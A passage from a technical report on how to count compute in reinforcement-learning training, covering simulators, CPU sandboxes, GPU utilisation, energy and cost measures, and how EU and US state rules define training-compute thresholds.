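| ManiSkill | CPU or GPU | GPU |
| Isaac Lab, BEHAVIOR | CPU or GPU | GPU |

Isaac Gym, which Nvidia introduced in 2021, made it common to run physics on the GPU. It simulates thousands of copies of a robot at once and keeps the results in GPU memory, so the policy and the learner can use them without copying data to and from the CPU. This suits small policies that control walking or grasping, because physics takes up much of their training time.

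A physics simulator can give the policy much the same experience on a GPU as on a CPU, but the FLOP count differs. On a GPU, the simulation is largely floating-point arithmetic. The hardware formula includes it automatically when the simulator shares chips with the learner, but 6PD omits it. On a CPU, the same physics is counted in the vCPU-hour line, and neither FLOP estimate includes it.

Developers can run physics simulations on CPUs or GPUs. *UniLab* (2026) presents a system that runs batches of simulations on CPUs and updates the policy on a GPU. It concludes that GPU simulation is an effective way to train robots efficiently but not a necessary one, because efficiency depends on whether the simulator, the learner and the transfer of data between them keep up with each other. Two developers could therefore train similar robots equally well but report quite different FLOP totals, depending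 on which hardware runs the simulation.

Rendering the images in BEHAVIOR requires ray-tracing hardware, which A100s lack, so Mi and colleagues added a machine with RTX 4090s. Counting only the A100s would miss that machine's compute.

### Why chips sit idle in robot training

Robot training alternates between CPUs and GPUs, and each often waits for the other. Mi and colleagues measured this on a machine with 56 CPU cores and eight A100s, using the OpenPI policy to control a robot doing household tasks in RoboCasa. Even with an asynchronous system, which collects new rollouts while the learner trains on earlier ones, the GPUs were idle 47% of the time. When they measured CPU use during rollouts, only 22 of the 56 cores were more than 50% busy.

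Most of the waiting comes from the way simulation and action generation take turns:

1. Every simulated robot carries out its next movement, and the system waits for the slowest one.
2. The GPU processes all the observations in one batch and generates new actions.
3. Every simulator waits for the batch to finish before it continues.

Overlapping rollouts with learning doesn't remove these waits, because they happen within the rollout. Steps also vary in length, since the simulator has more contacts and friction to calculate when a robot pushes several objects than when it moves through empty space. The average step took 40 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took 60 or more. With 100 simulators whose times vary independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one takes that long. When that happens, a typical simulator works for 40 milliseconds and waits for at least 20.

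The cores also run many small jobs, such as setting a motor's target or preparing an observation. Each job is too short to keep a core busy, and the operating system wastes more time by repeatedly moving jobs between cores. On the GPU, OpenPI generates actions by refining random numbers over several small passes. Memory speed limits these passes, and they use little of the chip's arithmetic capacity. For more than 75% of the time spent generating actions, the GPU used under 20% of its processing units.

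Mi and colleagues built EBRL to reduce the waiting. It divides the simulators into groups, so that one group runs while the GPU generates actions for another. Within a group, each simulator carries out its planned actions without waiting for the others, and free cores go to whichever simulator is likely to be slowest. Generation and learning share the same GPUs. In their tests, EBRL completed 1.3 to 3.5 times as many rollouts per second as the fastest existing system they compared it with. Turning off the overlap between groups cut its throughput by about 31%, more than removing either of its other two main features.

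In a separate test on LIBERO, EBRL finished 60 rounds of training about 2.5 times faster than a synchronous system, and both policies succeeded at about 98% of tasks. If the two runs used the same GPUs and similar rollouts, their operation counts would be about equal. A hardware estimate that assumes fixed utilisation would still be about 2.5 times higher for the slower run.

The ratio of simulator time to learner time also changes during a run. As the policy improved, it finished tasks sooner, and the average rollout became 31% shorter, so a ratio measured on the first day could be wrong by the last day.

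### Learned world models

A learned world model is a neural network that replaces the simulator's physics by predicting the next observation from the current one and the policy's action. The simulated search engine in *ZeroSearch* does something similar with text. World models can learn from video to simulate things that are hard to program, such as folding cloth, but their predictions can drift from what would really happen.

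A world model computes each step with one or more forward passes of a neural network, which run on accelerators. Suppose a model with 2 billion parameters generates a 1,000-token image in ten refinement passes. One step then takes 2 × 2 billion × 1,000 × 10 = 4 × 10¹³ FLOP, about as much as a 7-billion-parameter policy uses to generate and learn from 700 tokens. If the world model replaced a simulator that ran physics on CPUs, the FLOP total would rise by that amount at every step, even if the policy learned no more than before. Training the world model takes further compute, although a developer can spread it over several policies.

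A policy can also contain a world model. DreamZero, one of the robot policies that Mi and colleagues trained, generates predicted future images together with its next movements, then acts in an ordinary simulator. The policy's own parameters produce the images, so their compute counts as generation. If a separate network made the same predictions to replace the simulator, their compute would count as part of the environment.

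## Why CPU work is missing from FLOP totals, and how large it is in other units

Sandboxes, test suites and browsers mostly run on CPUs, and most FLOP totals leave them out, partly because of how people calculate the totals. Even a careful count would add almost nothing, because this work involves very few floating-point operations.

### Formulas without processors

The architecture formula, 6PD, and its longer versions cover only passes through neural networks. A test suite has no parameters and processes no tokens, so an estimator would have to measure its compute separately and convert the result into FLOP.

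An estimator could include CPUs in the hardware formula by adding a second product with their number, peak speed and utilisation. In practice, N almost always counts accelerators, because developers report those. For example, OpenAI Five's published figure omits the CPUs that ran its games.

Developers also draw CPUs from pools that several teams share, so the size of a cluster isn't enough to work out how much of it a training run used. At Amazon, Yan and colleagues used a cluster with 378 CPU machines of 96 vCPUs each, or about 36,000 vCPUs. At their largest, their coding runs reserved about 3,500 of these, or about 10%, for 1,728 rollout sandboxes.

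### What processors do when they compile and test

A coding agent's commands mostly search files, compile code, start an interpreter and run tests. SPEC CPU 2026, a standard collection of programs for comparing processors, includes several of these tools. In *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU 2026 on AMD EPYC 9755 Processor*, Kashyap, Ramanathan and Bhattacharya (2026), who work for AMD, ran one copy of each program at a time on an AMD server processor. The GCC and LLVM compilers and the Python interpreter each performed 0.00 billion FLOP per second after rounding, which means fewer than 5 million.

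Most instructions in these programs either move data to or from memory or are branches, which determine the next instruction. *SPEC CPU2026* (2026) gives the share of each type on an Intel processor. The table's last column comes from Kashyap and colleagues' AMD measurements.

| Program | Loads and stores | Branches | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 39% | 22% | Under 5 million |
| LLVM | 40% | 21% | Under 5 million |
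| Python interpreter | 44% | 21% | Under 5 million |
| SQLite, a database | 39% | 21% | About 30 million |
| Cppcheck, which looks for bugs in source code | 32% | 27% | Under 5 million |

Some environments do much more arithmetic. An ocean model in the same collection reached 10 billion FLOP per second on one core, and the fastest program reached 23 billion. A physics simulator for robots is probably closer to these than to a compiler. The machine that Mi and colleagues used for robot training had seven cores for each A100. If all seven had run at 23 billion FLOP per second, together they would have reached 0.05% of the A100's peak.

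### Amazon's sandboxes in FLOP

Amazon's coding runs reserved about 7 vCPUs for every B200 GPU. On most server processors a vCPU is one of two threads that share a core, so 7 vCPUs are 3.5 cores.

The processor that Kashyap and colleagues tested shows how much arithmetic a modern core could do. Its vector units are 512 bits wide, so each one handles 16 numbers of 32 bits at once. A core with two units that multiply and add in one step has a peak of:

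16 numbers × 2 operations × 2 units × 4.1 billion cycles per second = 262 billion FLOP per second

This is a generous figure, because 4.1 GHz is the fastest that any single core on the chip can run. The peak of a B200 is about 2,250 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. So for each GPU:

- reserved cores: 3.5 × 262 billion ≈ 0.92 trillion FLOP per second
- B200: 2,250 trillion FLOP per second
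- the cores' share of the combined peak: 0.04%

This share would stay small with other chips. With the H800's peak of 989.5 trillion FLOP per second, it would be 0.09%. Some newer server processors have matrix units that raise their peak more than tenfold, but compilers and test runners don't use them.

A B200 has the same peak as about 8,600 of these cores. Its peak is only 70 to 100 times that of the whole AMD processor, which has 128 cores. But Amazon's sandboxes reserved less than 3% of such a processor for each GPU.

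Only 10.5% of the CPU capacity that Amazon's sandboxes reserved was busy, and counting only that part lowers the share to 0.004%. The cores performed far fewer operations than even this share implies. If the busy cores did as little arithmetic as GCC or Python, all the sandboxes together performed at most 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one B200 at peak speed could do in about an eighth of a second. Some of the repositories may contain numerical code, but even if every busy core had run at 23 billion FLOP per second, the total would equal about ten minutes of one B200, compared with the roughly 21,400 GPU-hours that the 122 runs used over two weeks.

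The sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs, so their share of cost is 40 to 100 times their share of peak FLOP. The shares differ because peak FLOP capacity is more expensive on CPUs. At Amazon's public rates, a trillion FLOP per second of peak capacity costs about $0.38 an hour on a CPU and $0.009 on a B200. Customers pay for a CPU's memory and for cores that can run any program, including a compiler, rather than for floating-point speed.

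The table compares the same sandboxes with one B200 in four units.

| Unit | Reserved cores | Busy cores only |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP per second | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| All CPU instructions, against the GPU's FLOP | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Power | 1.0–2.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Cost | 1.7–4.0% | No reduction, because idle cores cost the same |

### Counting every instruction

Compilers do little floating-point work, so an obvious way to capture their compute is to count every operation the processor performs. Some laws do this in part by counting integer operations as well as floating-point ones.

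Kashyap and colleagues measured 3.67 instructions per clock cycle for the Python interpreter, which is 15 billion instructions per second at 4.1 GHz. Amazon's sandboxes kept 0.7 to 0.8 vCPUs busy per GPU, so at that rate they ran about 11 billion instructions per second. That is 0.005% of the 225 trillion FLOP per second that a B200 performs at a tenth of its peak. If all 7 reserved vCPUs had been busy all the time, the figure would be 0.05%. A vector instruction can perform 16 or more operations, but these programs run too few instructions for that to matter. Adding integer operations to the definition of training compute would therefore barely change the total for a run like Amazon's.

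Instruction counts also depend on the processor. *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope* (2026) compared x86 (which includes Intel's and AMD's server chips), Arm and RISC-V processors. Counts for most integer programs were comparable. For floating-point programs, Arm and RISC-V processors needed 25% more instructions than x86 on average, and one program needed 4.42 times as many on RISC-V. So counts for compiling and testing would be fairly similar across processors, but counts for a physics simulation could differ considerably.

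Even on one machine, the average time per instruction varies between programs. *SPEC CPU2026* reports 4.96 instructions per cycle for an encryption program and 0.55 for GCC on the same Intel processor. A million instructions of GCC would take about nine times as long as a million of the encryption program, partly because the compiler often waits for data from memory. An instruction count leaves out that waiting and the memory that an idle sandbox holds.

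### Counting vCPU-hours

A developer can log vCPU-hours without special equipment. If the ratio of 7 vCPUs per GPU held for all 122 of Amazon's runs, the rollouts in those runs reserved about 150,000 vCPU-hours, of which about 16,000 were busy.

vCPU-hours count all cores equally, although some are much faster. NVIDIA claims that Vera, the server processor it has started selling, runs sandbox work up to 1.5 times as fast as competing x86 chips, and in another post more than 1.8 times. Even if these claims are right, faster cores would not reduce Amazon's vCPU-hours much, because the rollout sandboxes mostly waited for the model. A processor 1.5 times as fast would shorten only the rest of their lifetime, saving 3% to 9% of the total. The vCPU-hours of a coding rollout therefore depend mostly on how long the model takes to generate text.

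vCPU-hours can't be usefully converted into FLOP, as the conversion above shows, so a developer can only report them on a separate line.

### Counting money

Money is the only one of these units that can also cover commercial judges, search engines and rented browsers, whose compute the developer can't see. It also includes memory and idle time. However, prices can change even if the amount of work stays the same.

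A total in dollars can also include spending on things other than computing. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, asked 18 people in the industry about the market for reinforcement learning tasks. Several agreed that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000 to buy, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. For comparison, the article cites an estimate by Mechanize, which builds environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on compute per task during training.

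If all of that $2,400 paid for GPUs, sandboxes at Amazon's ratio would add $41 to $96 per task, less than half the price of a typical cheap task. A single contract for exclusive tasks could cost more than all the processor time needed to run them, so a dollar total meant to describe compute should list the cost of buying tasks separately.

### Counting energy

Energy allows CPUs and GPUs to be compared without relying on market prices. The rated power of server chips gives a rough figure for Amazon's sandboxes. According to NVIDIA, the Vera processor has 88 cores and a power limit of 250 to 450 watts, or 2.8 to 5.1 watts per core. A 48-core Intel Xeon is rated at 330 watts, or 6.9 watts per core. At these rates, 3.5 cores would draw 10 to 24 watts, which is 1.0% to 2.4% of the roughly 1,000 watts that a B200 can draw.

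A measurement of a whole server gives a much larger CPU share. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, recorded the power of a server with two GPUs and two Xeon processors while a 27-billion-parameter model worked through 50 bug-fixing tasks, one at a time. The server drew 1,406 watts on average, of which the GPUs used 56%, the Xeon processors 24% and memory 1%. The remaining 19% went to fans, power conversion and other parts.

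Most of the 24% seems to be the power that two large processors need to keep a GPU server running, rather than energy used to run commands and tests. The processors took almost the same share, 23.5%, when the model solved maths problems without tools. They also drew about 340 watts when the server answered ordinary chat requests, whether it produced 401 or 1,494 tokens per second.

Tools probably ran for only about 2% of the experiment. GPU power averaged 785 watts, compared with about 800 watts while the model generated and about 150 watts while a tool ran. The server also had 48 cores per GPU, about 14 times as many as Amazon's sandboxes reserved. The experiment ran a finished model, so the 24% is weak evidence about training.

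CPUs can take a larger share in tool-heavy agents. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) cites a figure of up to 44% of dynamic energy for tool work on CPUs. Dynamic energy excludes the energy hardware uses when idle, so this is a different measure from Luo and colleagues' share of the whole server. *KAIROS* (2026), which presents a power-saving system for serving agents, still describes running the language model on GPUs as the dominant use of power in agent workloads.

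Assigning energy to one training run takes several steps when the machine does other work. *The Energy Blind Spot* describes the usual method for x86 processors:

1. Read the processor's total energy from a built-in counter.
2. Subtract the energy it would have used while idle.
3. Multiply the rest by the program's share of busy processor time.

The method doesn't assign idle energy, which may be a large part of the total for a sandbox that spends most of its time waiting. The method's first step is also impossible on some hardware. For example, NVIDIA's GB10, a chip for small desktop machines, has no energy counter for its CPU.

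Energy is also a poor measure of computation. Luo and colleagues' server used 63 times as much energy per generated token when it ran one agent at a time as when it answered many chat requests at once. Two developers could perform the same number of FLOP and use very different amounts of electricity, depending on how fully they used their GPUs.

### When GPUs wait for processors

Slow CPU work can still raise a FLOP estimate if the estimator uses the hardware formula. Suppose a run's GPUs reach 30% of their peak while they work but spend a fifth of the time waiting for tests to finish, so they average 24% over the run. An estimator who knows the number of GPUs and the length of the run, and assumes a typical 30%, will overstate the FLOP by 25%. If the GPUs wait for a share w of the time, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − w).

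The error depends on how many GPUs are waiting and for how long, and hardly at all on how much work the CPU does. If a one-minute test holds up eight B200s, the estimator adds 8 × 60 × 2,250 trillion × 30% = 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP that no chip performed. The test may have used fewer than 3 × 10⁸ FLOP.

In Amazon's runs, the learner waited for data 65% to 78% of the time. If its GPUs reached 30% utilization only while they were working, assuming 30% throughout would overstate the learner's FLOP by a factor of 2.9 to 4.5. Most of that wait was unrelated to processors. The time spent running tests alone would inflate the estimate by 9% to 12% in runs with one test suite, and by about 60% in runs with up to two.

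In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) found similar waits when they trained large open models on coding tasks. Qwen3-235B and GLM-5 are both mixtures of experts.

| Run | GPUs for learner and generation | Time the learner waited | Main feature of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, with long reasoning | 64 and 192 | 30% | 60% of started rollouts discarded |
| GLM-5 | 128 and 128 | 74% | Every rollout passed on 55% of problems |
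| Qwen3-235B, no long reasoning | 32–48 and 24 | 30–60% | Up to 960 rollouts attempted at once |
| Qwen3-235B, resuming unfinished rollouts | 32 and 64 | 60% | About 12 tool calls per rollout |

The main cause in all four was slow generation by the model. In the GLM-5 run, many finished rollouts were also useless because every answer in their group passed. Sandboxes became a serious problem only in the third run, where, at 960 simultaneous rollouts, some failed to start and others took up to an hour. Chen and colleagues later traced this to a limit on their account with the sandbox company.

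Their first run allows a rough check of the usual utilisation figure. The learner's 64 GPUs reached 10.5% of peak. If that figure applies only to the 70% of the time they were working, they did as much arithmetic as 4.7 GPUs at full speed. By the architecture formula, generation adds a third as much, or 1.6 GPUs' worth, which the discarded rollouts could raise to 3.9. All 256 GPUs together therefore did the work of 6 to 9 GPUs at peak, a utilisation of about 2.5% to 3.4%.

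Epoch AI's typical range for large training runs is 30–50%. Even the low end would overstate this run's FLOP by a factor of 9 to 12. The check leaves out any repeated processing of earlier turns. Counting it would raise the true figure, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. A developer can avoid the problem by counting tokens or measuring the arithmetic the chips performed, but an outside estimator usually knows only how many chips were used and for how long.

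This also means that adding CPU machines can lower a hardware-based estimate. If they shorten the wait, the run finishes sooner with the same FLOP, so an estimator who assumes fixed utilisation reports less compute. Mi and colleagues' faster system for robot training is an example.

CPU time makes up a larger share of an agent's running time when the GPU is faster. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) timed five kinds of agent on two machines. A coding agent spent 25% to 38% of its time running commands with the slower GPU, and up to 65% with the faster one. An agent that searched a large collection of documents spent more than 80% of its time on retrieval on both machines. Two of the paper's five authors work for Intel, which sells CPUs. These agents were answering requests rather than being trained, and a training system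 can hide much of the delay by letting the GPU work on other rollouts.

### Processors across whole fleets

Data centres are adding CPUs quickly, but most of the evidence doesn't separate CPUs used for training from those that run deployed agents. *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that data centres needed one CPU for every four to eight GPUs in the chatbot years, and attributes the rise in demand to deployed agents. It also reports that AMD, which sells these CPUs, now expects the CPU market to grow by 35% a year, up from an earlier forecast of about 18%, and to be worth $120 billion by the end of the decade.

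Intel's *The Rising CPU:GPU Ratio in AI Infrastructure* gives two separate causes for the rising ratio. The first is inference (running finished models), which Intel says needs more CPUs per GPU than training does, especially for agents. The second is reinforcement learning in complex 3D simulations. Intel sells CPUs, so it has an interest in both claims. The second claim fits the robot simulators that run their physics on CPUs, but it doesn't cover reinforcement learning on coding or maths.

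GPU servers already contain many CPU cores, which are often idle. *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (Swain, 2026) reports on a study of deployed agents by researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin. One workload made 580 calls to language models and 552 to tools. The servers' CPUs did little for long periods, then became very busy when tools ran. A server like Luo and colleagues', with 48 cores per GPU, would have enough spare cores for the 3.5 per GPU that Amazon used. But Amazon ran its sandboxes on separate machines, and bursts of tool use would make it hard to share cores with the software that feeds the GPUs.

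Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis and co-wrote *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, is quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dylan Patel on CPU bottleneck* as saying that 100 megawatts of GPUs once needed 1 megawatt of CPUs or less. He said CPUs now need much more power relative to GPUs, for both reinforcement learning and deployed agents, but he did not give the new ratio. He was speaking at an event with Daytona, a company that sells sandboxes. A rise above the old level is plausible for training, because by the rated-power estimate Amazon's coding sandboxes alone would need 1.0 to 2.4 megawatts per 100 megawatts of B200s. Patel also said that Amazon was installing three times as many CPU servers as a year earlier, but Amazon rents servers to customers of every kind, so the growth may have little to do with training.

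NVIDIA sells racks of CPUs for both uses. Its Vera CPU Rack holds up to 256 CPUs, and NVIDIA says it can run more than 22,500 sandboxes. That is one sandbox per core, about the same as the two vCPUs per sandbox at Amazon. At the 3.30 to 3.75 sandboxes per GPU in Amazon's runs, a full rack would serve 6,000 to 6,800 GPUs, or 83 to 95 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks.

NVIDIA also claims that every "AI factory", its name for a large AI data centre, needs millions of CPU cores. At Amazon's ratio, two million cores would serve about 570,000 GPUs, far more than most data centres have. Either most of those cores would serve deployed agents, or NVIDIA expects training runs to keep many more sandboxes open per GPU than Amazon's did. DeepSeek needed millions of simultaneous sandboxes while training V4.1, so some training runs may already do this.

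## What laws, guidelines and published estimates include

Laws that rely on training compute set a threshold in operations and usually define what counts toward it in a sentence or two. The definitions don't list judges, test suites or sandboxes, so developers must decide which of these to count. The European Commission has published detailed guidance, but it doesn't settle whether running a reward model during training counts.

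### The thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train normally counts as a model with systemic risk. Its provider, usually the developer, must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission then decides.

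The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these rules. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it has had little time to settle through enforcement how providers should count compute. It plans to review the guidelines as it gains experience.

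The Commission uses training compute in two other tests. A model that can generate language, or images or video from text, is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The consultation draft proposed 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

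For models without systemic risk, "training compute" in the guidelines covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, providers count a broader total, the cumulative compute used to train it. The questions below about generation and grading mostly concern this total.

California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same threshold and wording, and required companies to tell the federal government about models above it. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

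California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law's compute threshold covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The statute's text on Counsel Stack also covers developers who have started training and intend to reach the threshold, so a developer may need to estimate its compute before it knows how many judge calls the run will make.

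New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as closely tracking California's law. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the Illinois compute count includes the original training run plus material modifications to an earlier model. Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year, who may want to see how a developer counts its compute.

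### Counting the policy's own attempts

The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". For synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, they should count the forward passes that generated it, including those for data they discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the 10.

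Rollouts fit this description because the policy generates them, the learner trains on them, and developers normally keep them private. The compute for generating them should therefore count, including for rollouts that are discarded. But the only architecture formula in the guidelines, 6PD, leaves out generation. The Commission offers it as an approximation for some language models.

The Commission exempts compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Read literally, this exemption would let a developer leave out the compute used to generate its rollouts by publishing them. The Commission also exempts failed experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them.

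Text from a simulated user or search engine is harder to classify. The learner processes it as context but doesn't train the policy to produce it. A provider could reasonably call it private synthetic data, but the Commission doesn't discuss this.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reached a different rule for synthetic data. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. They recommend leaving out the compute that generates reusable data, because another developer could train on the same data. Providers would count a computation if the answer to either of these questions is yes:

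1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the current state of the model?

Generating rollouts passes the second test. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The system searched through many possible continuations to choose each move, which took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on the move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only the learner would have captured about 0.2% of the compute.

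Under California's definition, generating rollouts seems to count as computing for reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, doesn't mention rollouts in *Measuring Training Compute* (May 2024). The document excludes discarded versions of a model, but a discarded rollout is part of the run that produced the final model.

### Running a reward model or judge

The Commission's examples of compute that providers need not count include the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as value functions (critics) and reward models. The list doesn't mention the compute used to run these models, so the guidelines could be read as either including or excluding it.

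A provider could conclude that the compute used to run a reward model counts, because the scores determine how the learner changes the policy and the compute therefore contributes to the model's capabilities. The exemption for "purely diagnostic" work, such as evaluations, doesn't fit, because training uses the scores. The guidelines treat distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, similarly. They exempt the compute that trained the parent model but count the compute that generates its private outputs.

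A provider could also conclude that running a reward model doesn't count. Providers are only required to always include compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. A reward model's forward pass doesn't change the policy's parameters or generate text for the policy to learn from. In the example with 100 samples, something had to pick the best 10, but the Commission mentions only the compute for generating samples. It would also be odd to exempt training a reward model but count running it, since InstructGPT's reward model took more compute to train than to run.

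The first reading fits the wording better, because the Commission includes everything that contributed by default and the exemption covers only training. But a provider who chose the second reading would have a reasonable defence, at least until the Commission or the Court of Justice settles the question.

Counting the grader's compute can put a model over the threshold. Suppose a training run used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP without its grader, with 80% for pretraining and 20% for generation and the learner. For comparison, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's post-training took about 20% of its compute. The table adds three graders of the policy's size. The judge is the one from the earlier worked case, which checks ten criteria in separate calls.

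| Grader | Added FLOP | Total | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that outputs one score | 0.45 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Judge, with shared tokens cached | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.06 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Judge, no caching | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.46 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The same choice can change the result of the test for modified models. If a company uses 25% of the original model's training compute on generation and the learner, it stays below the one-third limit. Adding the cached judge raises the figure to 47%, which is above the limit.

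The choice of method can also determine which compute is counted, without anyone interpreting the rule. The Commission accepts both the hardware formula, which includes a reward model that shares the policy's GPUs, and the architecture formula, which leaves it out. Two providers could therefore report different totals for identical runs.

Erben and colleagues would count the compute for running a frozen preference model when its output depends on the model being trained, as when a reward model scores the policy's latest rollouts. They treat grading done before training differently. In their example, the research institute AllenAI trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse responses that a model such as GPT-4o had already graded. Erben and colleagues would leave out that grading because other developers could reuse the scores. They would count a forward pass by a frozen copy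 of Tülu because its output is useful only for training Tülu. That pass and the training on those pairs together took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of Tülu's total.

The same judge's compute would therefore count if the judge scored rollouts during training, but not if it scored a dataset with the same number of tokens in advance, a distinction the Commission does not make.

California's definition includes computing for reinforcement learning, which seems to cover a grader that runs during that training. None of the three states mentions reward models or judges in its definition.

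### Training a reward model

The Commission exempts the training of a reward model "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". When the policy is its own judge, as in DeepSeek-V4, training it to judge better updates the policy's own parameters. The exemption would then exclude this compute, while the rule on parameter updates would require counting it.

Under the Commission's rule on existing parameters, if a developer starts a model from parameters it has already trained, the compute used to train them counts. This suggests that the compute used to train DeepSeekMath-V2's judge should count toward its proof-writing policy, which started as a copy of the judge. InstructGPT's reward model remained a separate network, so the compute used to train it should not count. The most sensible way to reconcile the rules seems to be for providers to count training compute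 whenever the trained parameters end up in the released model.

Erben and colleagues also leave out the training of auxiliary models in most cases. They argue that nobody can reliably work out how much of a model's ability came from compute spent on another model. They would count both networks when the two train against each other, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and the other tries to detect fakes. A reward model that the developer keeps updating on the policy's newest rollouts comes close to this case.

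The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting models separately if they weren't trained together, such as a chat model and a separate safety filter. By the same logic, the compute used to train a separate reward model counts toward that model's total. However, the Forum's brief doesn't apply this rule to reinforcement learning or specify which model's total should include the compute used for scoring.

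### Verifiers, environments and processors

The Commission doesn't mention test suites, sandboxes or simulators. Its general rule could cover them, because they contribute to the model's capabilities, but its formulas have no obvious place for them.

The Commission's hardware formula probably doesn't cover CPUs. It defines N as the number of "GPUs or other hardware units", and a CPU is a hardware unit, but the Commission probably meant other accelerators such as Google's TPUs, because it describes the method elsewhere as tracking GPU usage. Including CPUs would barely change the result anyway, because providers who use different types of hardware take an average peak speed, weighted by the number of units of each type. The cores that Amazon's sandboxes reserved would add only the 0.04% estimated earlier.

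The phrase matters more for accelerators outside the main training cluster. A judge on its own GPUs, or a physics simulator that runs on GPUs, clearly uses the usual kind of hardware units, but whether those units belong in N depends on the general rule about contribution to capabilities. Erben and colleagues note that the hardware method is of limited use for models accessed through an outside company's API.

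They define N as the number of accelerators, so their total excludes CPU work. A verifier arguably passes their second question because its rewards depend on the policy's latest rollouts. Even if it counts in principle, its measured compute is zero when it runs on CPUs.

The US wording also covers the integer operations of compilers and test suites, but counting every instruction would add only about 0.005%, by the earlier estimate for Amazon's runs. The states probably included integer operations because chips can also train neural networks with integer arithmetic, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends counting integer and floating-point operations equally. The EU's thresholds cover only floating-point operations.

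A threshold in dollars, like the one in New York's original RAISE Act, would give processors more weight than a threshold in operations would. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a test of more than $100 million in total computing costs, in addition to 10²⁶ operations, and a separate $5 million test for distilled models. If sandbox bills had counted, a developer with a GPU bill of $97 million would have crossed the $100 million line once sandboxes cost 3.1% as much as the GPUs, which is within Amazon's range of 1.7% to 4.0%. Payments for judges and search engines could also have counted.

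The amendment removed that possibility. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's definition of a covered model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts the new threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations.

EU providers must document energy consumption as well as computing resources, and give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Energy figures could include the energy used by processors that a FLOP total leaves out, depending on what the provider measures.

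### How much the error margins allow

The Commission lets providers estimate compute with any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, but they must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The true total can therefore be up to 1.3 times the reported figure, which would leave about 23% of the true total unreported.

The margin allows for the difficulty of estimating, for example before training has finished. It probably does not allow a provider to leave out something it knows it should count, but an omission of this size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary uncertainty.

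Erben and colleagues suggest a similar allowance, under which providers wouldn't need to track in detail operations that add up to less than 20% of the total, although the regulator could still ask for them. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. The table applies all three to the earlier example, in which pretraining is 80% of the compute, excluding the grader.

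| Omitted grader | Share of the full total | Frontier Model Forum, 5% | Erben and colleagues, 20% | European Commission, 30% of the reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that outputs one score | 4.8% | Within | Within | Within (5%) |
| Judge, with shared tokens cached | 15% | Outside | Within | Within (17.5%) |
| Judge, no caching | 38% | Outside | Outside | Outside (62.5%) |

A large judge's compute can therefore exceed every allowance even when reinforcement learning is a small part of the run. The allowances also cover all errors together, so a provider who uses them up on the grader has no margin left for other approximations.

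For reinforcement learning, errors in utilisation can be much larger than any of these margins. The Commission's worked examples of the hardware formula assume 50% utilisation. A provider that assumed the same for the run by Chen and colleagues, whose chips reached an estimated 2.5% to 3.4% of peak, would overstate the FLOP by a factor of 15 to 20. To stay within 30%, the provider would have to measure utilisation or count tokens.

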